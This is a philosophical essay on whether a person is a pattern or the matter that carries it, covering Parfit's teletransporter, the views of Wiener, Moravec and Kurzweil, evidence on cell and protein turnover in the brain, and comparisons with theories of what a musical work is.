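# Pattern identity: is a person or a mind a structure over time, or the matter that carries it?

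## What does it mean to say that a person is a pattern?

Pattern identity, or patternism, is the view that a person is a pattern and process, and survives if and only if that pattern continues, whatever matter carries it. At present, a living brain and body carry the pattern. If the view is right, other atoms in the same arrangement could in principle carry it, and perhaps a computer could too, much as a piece of music can outlast any one instrument or recording. The idea belongs to the philosophical debate about personal identity, which in its modern form goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, though three of the best-known statements of the idea come from a mathematician, a roboticist and an inventor.

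### Persistence and the word "same"

Most people can pick themselves out of an old school photograph. The child in the picture was half their present size and believed things they no longer believe, so what makes them that child and not the one in the row below? Eric Olson uses an example like this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* to introduce the persistence question of what it takes for someone who exists now to exist at another time.

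What makes someone the same person over time is a separate question from how we can tell. Matching fingerprints are good evidence that the defendant is the man who broke in, but they don't make him that man, since he could lose his fingers and live, and a stranger could have identical prints. The first question also covers times when a human being may not be a person. We may want to know whether each of us was once an embryo, or could survive in an irreversible vegetative state, and the usual definitions of "person" exclude both embryos and human beings in that state.

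The word "same" is also ambiguous. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates its two meanings with billiard balls. Two white balls can be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, and still be two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is numerically identical to it, meaning that it is one and the same ball. When friends complain that someone "isn't the same person" since his wedding, they mean that his character has changed, not that he has died and been replaced. The persistence question is about numerical identity, which raises a difficulty for pattern identity, because sharing a pattern seems to be a kind of qualitative identity. Two prints of one photograph share a pattern but are still two prints. Anyone who thinks that a person is a pattern needs to explain how having the right pattern could make a later person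 numerically the same as an earlier one.

Part of the difficulty is that "pattern" can mean a type or a token. A type is a repeatable kind of thing, and a token is one particular occurrence of it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note to a daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two word types and four word tokens. Similarly, a wallpaper design is a type that can appear in a thousand houses, while the printed roses on one bedroom wall are a token that is destroyed if that house burns. If a person is a type, the person could occur in many places and outlast any one body, but it is hard to see how a type could have a headache. A token can plausibly have a headache, but it is much less clear that it could survive outside its original body.

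### The teletransporter

Philosophers test answers to the persistence question on an imaginary machine. In Parfit's story, a traveller on Earth steps into a cubicle and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record goes by radio to Mars, where a second machine uses new matter to build an exact copy of his brain and body. About an hour after the button press, a man wakes in a cubicle on Mars. To him, no time seems to have passed. He remembers the traveller's life up to pressing the button, and he has a cut on his lip where the traveller cut himself shaving that morning.

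Did the traveller get to Mars? Some readers of science fiction regard the machine as a way of travelling, as Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, notes, and others as a way of dying. The two camps need not disagree about a single physical event. They can agree on what the scanner did, what the radio signal carried and what the man on Mars remembers, and still disagree about whether he is numerically identical with the man who pressed the button. The case is useful because it separates things that in ordinary life always come together: the body's matter and its continuous existence both end, while its organisation and the psychology that goes with it carry on. For a patternist that is enough, and the traveller has arrived. (In a later version of the story the scanner leaves the original alive, which raises the separate problem of duplicates.)

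Not everyone thinks that such stories can teach us anything. W. V. Quine worried that they rely on our words having more meaning than past needs have given them. Parfit replies that the stories provoke strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves rather than about words. That seems right, but a strong reaction to the green button is much better evidence of what someone believes about survival than of whether that belief is true. Parfit himself goes on to argue that several of our beliefs about our own identity are false.

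### Wiener, Moravec and Kurzweil

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came to the idea through biology. Living bodies use feedback to keep their temperature, salt, oxygen and hormones within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. A change of one degree in body temperature is noticeable, and a change of ten degrees Fahrenheit is almost certain to kill. Food and air become flesh and old flesh leaves the body, but the arrangement that feedback maintains lasts. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) treated that arrangement as the test of personal identity: "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves." He compared people to whirlpools in a river, and the body's individuality to that of a flame rather than a stone.

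Wiener also concluded that the idea of a person travelling by telegraph is not absurd in itself, since a pattern can serve as a message and we already send messages by wire. People still disagree about this conclusion. The obstacles he saw were practical. A probe passing through every part of the body would tend to destroy tissue as it went, and keeping the organism stable in the meantime would mean slowing its activity to a level that most tissue could not survive.

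The name "pattern identity" comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who contrasted it with what he called the body identity position, in which a person is defined by the stuff of a human body and only continuity of that stuff preserves the person. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) located the essence of a person in "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" rather than the machinery underneath: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He applied the idea to a machine much like Parfit's and concluded that his pattern would pass from the dissolving body through the beam and into a new body without ceasing to exist.

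The inventor Ray Kurzweil also starts from the fact that the body's particles come and go. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil (2023) likens himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream" as it rushes past the rocks, where the molecules change every millisecond but the pattern can last for years. He adds that his own pattern changes too, but slowly and without a break from his past self. Yet he seems less sure of patternism than his reputation suggests, because a few paragraphs later he imagines someone copying him in his sleep and decides that the copy would not be him.

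The word "process" matters in Moravec's phrase "pattern *and process*". On this view, a person is something that unfolds in time, each stage growing out of the one before, like Wiener's flame, Kurzweil's stream or a whirlpool. A whirlpool exists only while water is turning. If the river freezes, the shape may remain in the ice, but the whirlpool is gone. Similarly, a complete record of someone's brain at one moment might be enough to restart the process, but nobody is thinking or feeling anything in the record itself.

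Moravec does not consistently treat a person as a process as well as a pattern. His favourite illustration is the sentence "I am not jelly", which stays one message as it passes from his brain through a keyboard and into thousands of printed books. But a sentence is all there at once and doesn't have to do anything to remain the same sentence. The traveller in the beam is likewise information in transit, with no mental process running, yet Moravec counts him as still in existence. Taking the process seriously raises a different difficulty. Moravec concedes that a backup tape would hold you as you were when it was made, "a slightly different person". In the billiard-ball sense that is only a qualitative difference, and everyone changes in that way over a morning. If it were a numerical difference, nobody would survive the morning. A patternist therefore has to explain how a pattern can change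 and still be the same pattern, and saying that "the process continues" is only part of the explanation.

### What the view adds to its neighbours

Two other claims are often held alongside pattern identity, and both are weaker. The first, multiple realisability, is the claim that one mental state or process can occur in different physical materials, so that pain, for example, might occur in a human brain, in an octopus and perhaps in a suitable machine. This is a claim about what could have a mind, and it doesn't settle what makes anyone the person they are. You can consistently believe that a computer might one day think and feel but that no computer could ever be you. Even philosophers who think we are animals can accept multiple realisability, since their view is compatible with wholly inorganic people such as gods or intelligent robots, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points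 out.

The other claim is that a person persists by psychological continuity. Parfit defines this in terms of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. A person today and a person yesterday are strongly connected if the number of direct connections between them is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of these strong connections. The chain is needed because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connection is not. You remember much of yesterday and almost nothing of a particular Tuesday twenty years ago, but you are still the person who lived through that Tuesday. Parfit's criterion also requires that the chain has the right kind of cause and does not branch into two later people.

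Whether a person survives teletransportation depends on what counts as the right cause of psychological continuity. The narrow version of the criterion requires the normal cause, in practice the same living brain, so the man on Mars is somebody else. He is the traveller on the wide version, which accepts any reliable cause. Someone can therefore hold that persistence is entirely a matter of psychological continuity and still refuse to use the teletransporter.

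One can accept psychological continuity without believing that a person is a pattern. Psychological continuity is a condition for a person to last through time, and it doesn't settle what kind of thing a person is. A chess club lasts as long as its members keep meeting under its rules, but the club is not the same thing as its continued existence. Philosophers who accept psychological continuity disagree about what we are. Some think that a person is a material thing made of the same matter as a human animal but able to separate from it. Others think that a person is a stretch of an animal's existence, as childhood is a stretch of a life.

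Popular writing tends to lose this distinction. An article in Nautilus about merging with machines describes the psychological continuity view as the view that you *are* your overall psychological configuration, and equates that with Kurzweil's "pattern". Arguments for the modest claims then seem to support the ambitious one. One example is the argument that a person could survive uploading, which means recreating their mind on a computer from information in the brain. As Olson reconstructs it, the person in the computer would have mental properties that resemble yours and are caused by them, much as yours today resemble and are caused by yesterday's. On this reasoning, that is what it takes to continue existing, so that person would be you. The argument assumes that minds are possible in computers and that a generous version of psychological continuity is true, but not that anyone is a pattern.

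Pattern identity is the stronger claim because of the word "is". If a person is a pattern, then whatever is true of the person is true of the pattern, so the pattern thinks, was born in a certain town and can die. A patternist has to defend these claims as well as the verdict on the teletransporter.

### The rival answers

Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism and persists as organisms do, which for most of them has nothing to do with psychology. On that view, if surgeons moved your brain into another head, you would stay behind as the body without a brain. This differs somewhat from Moravec's body identity, since organisms replace their matter all the time. An animalist can agree with Wiener that a person, like a whirlpool, persists while its matter changes, but deny that a person could travel by telegraph.

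Another group identifies us with our brains, or with some part of them. On this view you would go wherever your brain went, so a transplant would give you a new body. The teletransporter would kill you, because it destroys the brain and builds another.

Plato, Descartes and Leibniz took a person to be a soul, an immaterial thing without parts. Survival then depends on where the soul goes, and neither the scanner's record nor the memories of the man on Mars would settle that.

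Finally, some philosophers deny that the self exists or that the word "I" refers to anything. If they are right, there was nobody to survive the trip to Mars, and strictly speaking, nobody survives a night's sleep either.

Patternists have much more support among philosophers on what it takes for a person to survive than on what a person is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing on persistence since the early twentieth century have favoured some form of psychological continuity, but there is no consensus or dominant view on what we are. The encyclopedia lists seven main proposals, none of them called "pattern". The closest is David Hume's idea that each of us is a bundle of perceptions, but Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, reports that neither Hume's answer nor Descartes's is central to the debate today. The positive answers that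 Madden describes philosophers as taking seriously are that we are brains and that we are organisms, both of which rest on empirical evidence.

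## Does the replacement of the body's matter show that a person is a pattern?

The best-known argument for pattern identity starts from the fact that bodies eat, breathe and excrete. Kurzweil states its first step boldly: "I'm a completely different set of stuff than I was a month ago." The whole argument runs roughly like this:

1. The atoms in a person's body gradually leave it, and others take their place.
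2. The person stays the same person throughout.
3. So the person is not that particular collection of atoms.
4. The only thing that lasts through the exchange is the pattern that the atoms form.
5. So the person is that pattern.

Hardly anyone doubts that people survive as metabolism replaces matter in their bodies, except philosophers who deny that there are selves at all. It is much less obvious that all the atoms are replaced, or that only the pattern lasts. Biologists can check whether all the atoms are replaced, but whether only the pattern lasts is a philosophical question.

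### New cells

An adult body replaces about 330 billion of its roughly 30 trillion cells every day, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021). Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimated this figure from the available statistics on the most common types of human cell. At that rate, the body makes its own weight in new cells every year and a half. It makes as many cells as it contains in 80 to 100 days, which Mark Fischetti, writing in *Scientific American*, calls "the equivalent of a new you".

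That phrase is misleading, because the body replaces some kinds of cell often and others rarely. Blood cells account for about 90% of the cells replaced each day. By weight, blood makes up around half of the turnover and the lining of the gut another 40%. Fat and muscle cells make up about 72% of the weight of our cells, and Fischetti gives their average lifespans as 12 and 50 years. The body can therefore produce as many new cells as it contains while many of its old cells remain.

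Many cells in the brain are long-lived. Researchers can date them because nuclear weapons tests roughly doubled the carbon-14 in the atmosphere between 1955 and 1963. After the test ban treaty, the excess fell by half about every 11 years as the oceans and living things absorbed it. Plants take carbon from the air, and people eat plants or animals that ate plants, so the carbon-14 in a human body closely follows the level in the air. A cell makes new DNA when it divides and keeps that DNA after its last division, so the carbon-14 in its DNA shows roughly when the cell formed.

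Spalding, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2005), in *Retrospective Birth Dating of Cells*, used this method to compare tissues. In people with an average age of about 35, the cells of the small intestine were less than 11 years old on average. In two people aged 37 and 38, cells in the muscle between the ribs were about 15 years old on average. Neurons separated from the other cells of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, were as old as the people themselves, to within the method's margin of two years.

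Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues (2006), in *The Age of Human Cerebral Cortex Neurons*, examined all the lobes of the cortex in seven people. Five were born before the bomb tests, so any neurons they formed afterwards would contain extra carbon-14. The team detected no such neurons, and estimated that they could make up at most 1% of the total by the age of 72. Carbon dating could miss neurons that form and soon die, so the team also examined the brains of cancer patients who had received a chemical label that dividing cells absorb. None of the labelled cells in the cortex were neurons. The samples are small, but the two methods have different weaknesses and their results agree.

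The brain does replace some of its other cells. *The Lifespan and Turnover of Microglia in the Human Brain* reports that microglia, the brain's immune cells, are on average only 4.2 years old, and that the brain replaces about 28% of them a year. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, may be an exception among neurons. According to *Sex Steroids, Adult Neurogenesis, and Inflammation in CNS Homeostasis, Degeneration, and Repair*, Spalding and others estimated in 2013 that it gains about 700 neurons a day, which is a turnover of 1.75% a year in about a third of its neurons. Other researchers have found no new neurons there in adults, and *Tracking cell turnover in human brain using 15N-thymidine imaging mass spectrometry* describes the matter as still intensely debated. Either way, most of the brain's neurons form before birth and the body never replaces them, as Ernst and Frisén (2015)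 point out in *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans*, so the popular idea that we get an entirely new set of cells every few years is false.

### New molecules in old cells

Kurzweil says that our neurons stay but their molecules change. In a 2005 passage that the philosopher Susan Schneider quotes in Nautilus, he wrote that neurons change all of their molecules within a month. The age of the cells doesn't show whether he is right, because a cell can last eighty years and keep few of its original molecules.

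Wiener had early evidence of this kind from studies that tagged chemical elements and followed them through the body. He took their results to show that turnover in every part of the body was much higher than people had long thought possible. Later work mostly supports him. In *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018) fed mice a heavy form of lysine, an amino acid that animals have to get from food, and measured how fast it appeared in brain proteins. In the cortex, most proteins had half-lives of between 3 and 13 days. After a month, about a thousandth of the original protein is left if the half-life is 3 days, and about a fifth if it is 13 days.

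A new protein may contain old atoms. In Fornasiero and colleagues' model, only about half of the lysine in newly made mouse brain protein comes straight from food. The rest comes from older proteins that the body has broken down, so an atom can move from one molecule to the next without leaving the animal. Figures for protein turnover therefore overstate how fast the body's matter is replaced.

Some proteins also last far longer than a month. *Identification of Long-Lived Proteins Reveals Exceptional Stability of Essential Cellular Structures* (Toyama, Savas and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats were raised on food containing a heavy form of nitrogen until the age of six weeks, then switched to normal food. The researchers looked for the heavy nitrogen up to a year later. In neurons, as much as 85% of one histone, a protein that helps to package DNA, was still the old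 material after 12 months. The neurons had also completely replaced one group of proteins in their nuclear pores, the channels between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell, but still had about a quarter of the original proteins in another group. Because the groups changed at different rates, the researchers concluded that cells keep a pore and replace its parts one group at a time, rather than replacing the whole pore at once.

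DNA is the clearest counterexample to Kurzweil's claim. Carbon dating works on neurons only because the carbon in their DNA has been there since around the time the person was born. The amount is small, about 2 milligrams for a billion neurons, based on Spalding and colleagues' figure of 30 micrograms of carbon in the DNA of 15 million cells. But because that carbon stays in place, a person's matter is not "completely different" after a month, or even after a lifetime.

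The body replaces most of the molecules in its cells, many of them within days or weeks, but replacing a single atom would be enough for the argument, because a collection of atoms that loses one member is a different collection. If you were identical with the atoms in your body this morning, you would have ceased to exist at your next breath. So the argument is right that a person is not a particular collection of atoms. Someone could still hold that you are only the atoms that never leave, but then you would be a little carbon and some long-lived protein scattered through your nervous system. It is hard to see why those atoms should be special, when others of the same kind would do the same job.

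### What else lasts

The argument wrongly claims that only the pattern lasts. Kurzweil considers whether he is the stuff he is made of or its pattern, and he chooses the pattern because the stuff changes. Schneider's article sets up a similar choice. It describes the materialist view as the claim that you are essentially the material of your body and brain, and points out that the material of your first-grade body is gone.

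The choice between pattern and matter leaves out the organism, which is a material thing but isn't identical with any one batch of material. If we are organisms, as animalists think, we should expect our matter to be replaced, since an animal that stopped exchanging matter with its surroundings would soon die. This turnover refutes Moravec's "body identity" if the term means that a person lasts only as long as the same atoms do, but not if it means that a person lasts as long as a living body does.

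The Weizmann Institute of Science compares the body to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. Many people think that the ship at the end is the ship that first set sail. They can say that it is a wooden object made of different planks at different times, without concluding that it is a pattern.

The replacement of the body's matter is no evidence for patternism over animalism. Both views imply that a person survives it, because in ordinary life the organism and its pattern last together. The views disagree about cases where the pattern continues without the organism, as in the teletransporter, and metabolism never produces such a case.

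The argument may also count against the view that a person is a pattern. If a change of matter shows that you are not your matter, a change of pattern should show that you are not your pattern, and a fifty-year-old's memories and habits are very different from those they had as a child. Kurzweil's answer that the change is slow and unbroken is reasonable, but someone who thinks a person is a body can give the same answer, since the body's matter is also replaced bit by bit. The replacement of matter therefore doesn't favor patterns over bodies, because both last if a thing can change gradually and remain the same thing, and neither does if it can't.

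The argument also depends on which pattern is meant. Milo, commenting on his cell counts, says the body is both new and the same because it keeps the same ratios of cells as individual cells come and go. Those ratios do last, but they are part of what makes a human body healthy. Your neighbour has roughly the same ones, so a pattern that makes you the person you are has to be much more specific.

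### The whirlpool

Wiener's comparison with a whirlpool supports only part of the pattern view. A whirlpool outlasts its water, so it is not that water, but it doesn't follow that it is a shape. If another river has a whirlpool of exactly the same width, depth and speed, there are two whirlpools. If the first disappears because someone moves the rock that causes it, it doesn't continue to exist in the other river. If heavy rain instead makes the first one twice as wide, it is still the same whirlpool, although its shape has changed.

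The whirlpool at one o'clock is a continuation of the whirlpool at noon because the turning water keeps drawing in more water and setting it turning. Wiener similarly locates an organism's individuality in "a certain continuity of process", together with its memory of the effects of its past development. An animalist could accept the continuity of process but would disagree with Wiener's treatment of the pattern as a message, because a message can reach Mars even if the process it describes has stopped on Earth.

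A patternist can fairly object that two whirlpools in two rivers are alike only by coincidence, whereas the man on Mars is the way he is because of the traveller. But suppose an engineer measures every current in the first whirlpool, stops it, and uses the measurements to start an identical one in the other river. The first whirlpool is then part of the cause of the second. Most people would probably still say that the engineer had made a new whirlpool, though perhaps with less confidence.

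Wiener's comparison with a flame supports the opposite conclusion. If you light one candle from another and blow the first one out, you can naturally say you have moved the flame, even though the wick and wax are new. But we count whirlpools and flames rather loosely, and it is doubtful that anyone's survival depends on how we count them.

### Why should the manner of exchange matter?

Patternists have a good reply to this. If a living body can exchange its atoms and still be the same body, then no particular atom matters. The man on Mars has new atoms in the old arrangement, but the traveller would soon have had many new atoms even if he had stayed at home. Anyone who thinks he would have survived that exchange but dies in the cubicle has to explain how the manner of the exchange makes the difference.

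The speed at which matter is replaced is a weak reason to deny that a person survives the replacement. Kurzweil points out that ordinary replacement is already rapid, and the half-lives of brain proteins, which are a few days, support him. It would be odd if a person could survive the replacement of a protein in three days but not in three seconds.

A better answer is that in metabolism the new matter joins something that is already alive. The nuclear pores that Toyama and colleagues studied are a small example, in which old and new proteins work side by side in a structure that persists throughout. In the teletransporter, no part of the new body ever works alongside any part of the old one. Similarly, a car whose owner has replaced its parts one by one over twenty years is still the old car, while a new car of the same model is not, though both may be full of new parts.

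The patternist can accept that there is a difference and still ask why it should matter for survival. The rule for telling a repaired car from a new one is useful to owners and insurers, but that doesn't make it a good guide to whether someone has died. Kurzweil argues that copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him, and that gradual replacement amounts to the same thing. But his body is always replacing its own matter, so he wonders whether someone else keeps taking his place. Anyone confident that they survived the past month has to reject part of this reasoning. A committed patternist will deny that the copying would have been the end of him, and an animalist will deny that metabolism is a slow way of being copied.

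## How far does the comparison with a musical work hold?

Music suits pattern identity better than Wiener's comparison with a whirlpool in a river. A whirlpool persists while its water changes, but it can't be sent anywhere. A patternist needs an example of something that can leave its present matter altogether, travel as a message, and still be the same thing when it starts up again elsewhere. Bach's keyboard pieces seem to have done this for three hundred years. How much this helps the patternist depends on what a piece of music is, and philosophers disagree about that nearly as much as they disagree about what a person is.

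### One invention in five forms

The score of Bach's Two-Part Invention in C, a short keyboard piece, preserves the pitches, their order and their relative lengths, but not the sound itself. For example, it records an F sharp in the fourth measure, a detail mentioned in Dodd and Letts's *Types, Tokens, and Talk about Musical Works* (2017). In *Works of Music*, the philosopher Stephen Davies (2021) describes most scores as instructions to performers. These instructions are incomplete, because composers often leave out ornaments that they expect a trained player to add. A score is useful only to someone who knows the conventions.

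When a harpsichordist plays the invention, the F sharp becomes an actual sound at a particular moment. The player also decides what the score leaves open, such as the exact speed and the tiny delays that shape a phrase. Two performances can differ in all of this and be equally faithful to the score. Each lasts a minute or two, and nobody thinks the invention stops existing when a performance ends.

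A piece played on a piano has the same notes as on a harpsichord but a different tone colour, because a piano strikes its strings and a harpsichord plucks them. The pitches may differ too, because musicians now tune higher than they did in Bach's day. Fisher, in *Musical Works as Structural Universals*, cites William Webster's remark that Bach would be surprised to hear his Mass in B minor in what to him was C sharp minor. Fisher concludes that old and new performances share the relations between the notes, while the notes themselves are only similar. If that is right, much of what we recognise as a particular piece is a set of relations, which would support the patternist view.

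A recording of the piano performance keeps details that the score leaves out, such as the pianist's timing and touch on that occasion. It may also contain a performance that never took place, since engineers often combine several takes to remove mistakes. Leech-Wilkinson, in *The Changing Sound of Music*, warns that recording techniques changed throughout the twentieth century, so anyone who studies performances through recordings has to know how engineers made those recordings. The groove in a vinyl disc, like the score, is not itself a sound. Davies calls it an encoding, which a suitable machine can turn back into sound.

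A digital file is a string of numbers that a computer can copy perfectly or send by radio. Some music files encode a particular performance, while others encode only the notes, much as a score does.

The invention seems to be present in the two performances, and whenever someone plays the recording or the file. The paper, the disc and the file are only means of producing it. Puy (2026), in *Structural Universals, Types and Musical Works*, points out that the parts of a score are bits of paper and ink arranged in space, whereas a sound structure needs sounds arranged in time. By the same reasoning, the record that crosses to Mars in Parfit's story is a means of producing a person, not a person. Yet the invention seems to go on existing when it isn't being played anywhere, and a theory of musical works has to explain how it can. A patternist who thinks that the traveller exists halfway to Mars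 has to explain something similar.

### Originals and copies

A forger who reproduced every visible detail of Constable's *The Haywain* would produce a second painting, as Dodd (2008) points out in *Musical Works*, whereas each performance of a concerto gives its audience the concerto itself. Nelson Goodman built a theory on this contrast in *Languages of Art* (1968). He calls an art autographic if even the most exact copy of a work is not genuine, and allographic if any correct copy is genuine. Painting is autographic, while music and literature are allographic.

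Goodman explains the difference by the fact that music and literature have notations. Anyone can check a copy of a poem letter by letter without knowing who printed it, and if the letters are right, it is the poem. Painting has no notation to separate the features that a copy must share from those that don't matter, so only an object's history can show that it is the Constable. A forger could fake Bach's manuscript, which is a particular object, but not the invention.

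Pattern identity treats people as allographic, meaning that an accurate copy is as genuine as the original. A defender of body identity would call the man on Mars a forgery, however accurate. The scanner's record is closer to a perfect photograph of a painting than to a score, because a notation such as a score has to separate what matters from what doesn't, and an exact record of every cell doesn't do that.

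Goodman's rule for correct copies is also too strict for people. He held that if a musician plays even one wrong note, the work has not been performed, because otherwise a series of small errors could lead from one piece to a different one. Davies objects that musicians expect wrong notes and still accept that they are hearing the piece. A patternist has to agree with Davies, because everyone changes in small ways every day, and under Goodman's rule no one would remain the same person from one day to the next.

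Alward (2020), in *Multiplicity, Audibility, and Musical Continuity*, groups people with paintings rather than with novels. A novel such as Trollope's *Barchester Towers* would survive if one accurate copy survived, and anyone who read that copy would be reading the novel. If a fire destroyed Robert Rauschenberg's *Erased de Kooning* and left only a molecule-for-molecule duplicate, the work would be gone, even if the duplicate offered viewers everything the original did. Alward then imagines a woman, Jane, and her exact double, and says it would be a mistake to treat Jane as a type and the double as one of her tokens. That seems right if the double resembles Jane by chance, but it is less clear if a machine built the double from a scan of Jane, and Alward gives no separate argument for that case.

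Judgements about art also depend on custom, while judgements about survival seem not to. Alward counts copies of a novel as the novel because readers and critics do. If museums and their visitors came to treat perfect duplicates of paintings as the paintings, they might eventually be right. It is much harder to believe that passengers could survive the teletransporter because their society had changed how it talks about them.

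### Does the instrument belong to the work?

The move from harpsichord to piano raises the question of whether the medium matters to a musical work. Sonicists think a work's identity depends only on how it sounds. According to Davies, Peter Kivy thought tone colour was no part of the work, and so allowed that a choir of kazoos could give an authentic performance of a Beethoven symphony. Dodd counts tone colour as part of the sound, so he thinks a violin concerto has to sound as if it is played on a violin, but doesn't have to be played on one. Instrumentalists reply that some of a work's qualities depend on how the players make the sound. For example, a passage that sounds daring on a violin may not seem daring if we know it comes from a synthesiser.

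Davies thinks the answer depends on the musical practice of the time. Even if Mozart preferred clarinets in his Symphony No. 39, it isn't clear that he could make them compulsory in 1788. Brahms could, because by his time orchestras had standard instruments and composers could expect skilled players. Davies also distinguishes thin works from thick ones. "Happy Birthday" is thin because it is little more than a tune, its words and an implied harmony, and people can play it on almost any instrument. A Mahler symphony is thick because its instruments, phrasing and dynamics are all part of the work.

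These positions have rough counterparts for people. Someone who thinks a person is a thin pattern, perhaps a set of memories and values, will expect people to survive more kinds of transfer than someone who thinks the pattern includes the fine detail of a particular brain. But everyone in the musical dispute agrees that the piano makes sounds, and they disagree only about whether those sounds amount to this work. If a computer replaced a brain, people would also disagree about whether there was any experience at all, which the debate about instruments doesn't help to settle. That worry is related to Plato's discussion of whether the soul is like the tuning of a lyre.

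### What kind of thing is a musical work?

Dodd thinks that a work is a type of sound event, as the Union Jack is a type of flag. A type is defined by the condition that something has to meet to be one of its tokens, so the invention would have been the same type if nobody had ever played it. This simply explains how one piece can sound in two cities on the same evening. But on this view, types of this kind exist at all times, so Bach discovered the invention, however creatively. Nobody can destroy it or alter it, and changing one note would give a different work.

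If a person were an abstract type, you would have existed in the Jurassic, and no murderer could end your existence. That immortality would not be worth having, since countless possible people who were never born would have it too. You would also become a different type with each new memory, unless the type somehow covered your whole life in advance. Both problems arise whether or not an abstract type could think.

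Fisher tries to locate musical works in actual sounds by treating each work as a structural universal, a complex property that something has when its parts have certain properties and stand in certain relations. Being a methane molecule is one such property, because it requires four hydrogen atoms bonded to one carbon atom. Similarly, a performance has the property of being Beethoven's Second Symphony because of its sounds and the relations between them. On this view, such properties exist in their instances, so a work begins with its first performance and ends when there will never be another.

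Puy defends types against this proposal by objecting that if the symphony exists only in its performances, it doesn't exist on a night when nobody is playing it. Fisher denies that works go in and out of existence in this way, and compares a work performed on different dates to the redness of two footballs, which is in two places without crossing the space between them. Puy considers a looser rule, on which a property continues to exist after its first instance. But then nobody could destroy a work, and Fisher's theory would lose one of its claimed advantages over types.

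Puy also imagines musicians today premiering a piece by Bach whose score has turned up after centuries. On Fisher's view, the work comes into existence today and the performers create it, or Bach shares the credit at most. Puy adds that a work seems to be something players interpret and listeners judge, whereas a property is only a feature of performances. He concludes that types explain more, but concedes that they can't explain how a work could be destroyed.

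The objection about silent nights matters most for people. If a person is a property that exists only in a working brain or something like it, the traveller is nowhere while the signal is travelling. A patternist could follow Fisher and say that the traveller exists on Earth and later on Mars, but not in between. That is consistent, but the patternist would have to give up Moravec's claim that his pattern would pass through the beam without ceasing to exist.

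Levinson (2011), in *Indication, Abstraction, and Individuation*, argues that a musical work is a structure of notes as indicated by a composer in a particular historical setting. When Chopin composed a mazurka, he picked out a sequence of notes that was already available and so established a rule for future pianists. On this view, Chopin created something, and a composer who arrived at the same notes in a very different setting would have created something else. Dodd cites Stefano Predelli's objection that showing someone the tallest building on campus doesn't create a new object, the building-as-shown-by-you. Levinson replies to this kind of worry that pointing is over in a moment, whereas composing sets up a lasting rule. That explains why composing matters more than pointing, but it is still not obvious that a new rule requires a new object.

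Levinson's theory has an attractive result when applied to people. A stranger in another galaxy who by chance had all your apparent memories would not be you, because the stranger's pattern would have the wrong origin, while the pattern of the man on Mars has the right one. But unlike a musical work, a person has no composer, and nothing at the start of a life specifies how the rest of it should go.

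Guy Rohrbaugh thinks works are historical individuals. Magnus (2011), in *Historical individuals like Anas platyrhynchos and 'Classical Gas'*, explains the idea with "Classical Gas", Mason Williams's 1968 guitar piece. The piece could have had a slightly different note, new arrangements can change what counts as playing it, and it could one day cease to exist. It depends on its embodiments, which include recordings, sheet music and performances. Only some of these are occurrences of the piece; sheet music in a drawer is not.

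Dodd objects that this doesn't explain why works are repeatable, since one thing can depend on another without being an occurrence of it. He also finds the category obscure. Magnus answers that most biologists already think of species as historical individuals. If molecules in a distant galaxy came together at random in the form of a female mallard, the result would not belong to the species, because it would have no place in the mallards' shared history.

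Of all these theories, Rohrbaugh's probably fits people best. People could have turned out differently, they change, and they come into existence and die. The complaint about repeatability is also less serious for people, because they have not so far had to be repeatable. The theory even lets Moravec say that, on the way to Mars, the traveller has an embodiment but no occurrence. But calling the signal an embodiment of the traveller doesn't show that it is one, and a body-identity theorist will say that the signal only describes someone who has died.

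Alward defends the related view that a work is a continuant, something that persists through time, and that its performances are stages in its history. A performance belongs to a work only if the players intend to play that work and their plan fits the original score or performance as closely as the tradition requires. Alward used to think that performances could form a chain, each continuous with the one before. He now doubts this, because small departures add up. Suppose Neil Young's performance of "Rockin' in the Free World" in Regina departs from the original as far as the tradition allows, and his performance in Lethbridge six months later departs just as far from the one in Regina. The Lethbridge performance may no longer be of the same song, so Alward compares every performance directly with the original.

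People seem to need the opposite solution, Parfit's overlapping chain. Hardly anyone thinks a woman of eighty has to match the six-year-old she once was to be the same person.

In *Defending Musical Perdurantism* (2006), Ben Caplan and Carl Matheson argue that a musical work is a concrete object, the sum of its performances. On this view, each performance is a temporal part of the work, as the first movement is a part of a performance. Dodd objects that nobody could hear a whole work, because most of its parts are always in the past or the future. Magnus accepts that audiences hear a whole performance but not the whole work, so the objection depends on intuitions that not everyone shares.

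Another of Dodd's objections, which matters more for persons, is that a temporal part of something need not be an occurrence of it. His example is the fifth minute of the 1975 Cup Final, which is a temporal part of the football match but not an occurrence of it. Similarly, if people are sums of temporal parts, last Tuesday is a part of your life and not a performance of you. Moruzzi (2016), in *Defending Musical Stage Theory*, avoids sums by holding that each performance is itself a work, though we group performances together in everyday talk. Applied to people, this view would make each brief stage of a life a person.

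A patternist can't take much encouragement from how well some of these theories fit people. Davies points out that the theories that treat works as sums or stages came into the philosophy of music from debates about material objects and personal identity. Their fit with people is therefore unsurprising, and Davies doubts that they fit music.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Music and thought both take time, and in both the order matters. The notes of the invention would be noise if played all at once, and a person's thoughts would presumably make no more sense if they happened that way. A piece of music can also survive a complete change of medium. The idea of such survival is therefore not absurd in itself, but it doesn't follow that a person could survive the same change.

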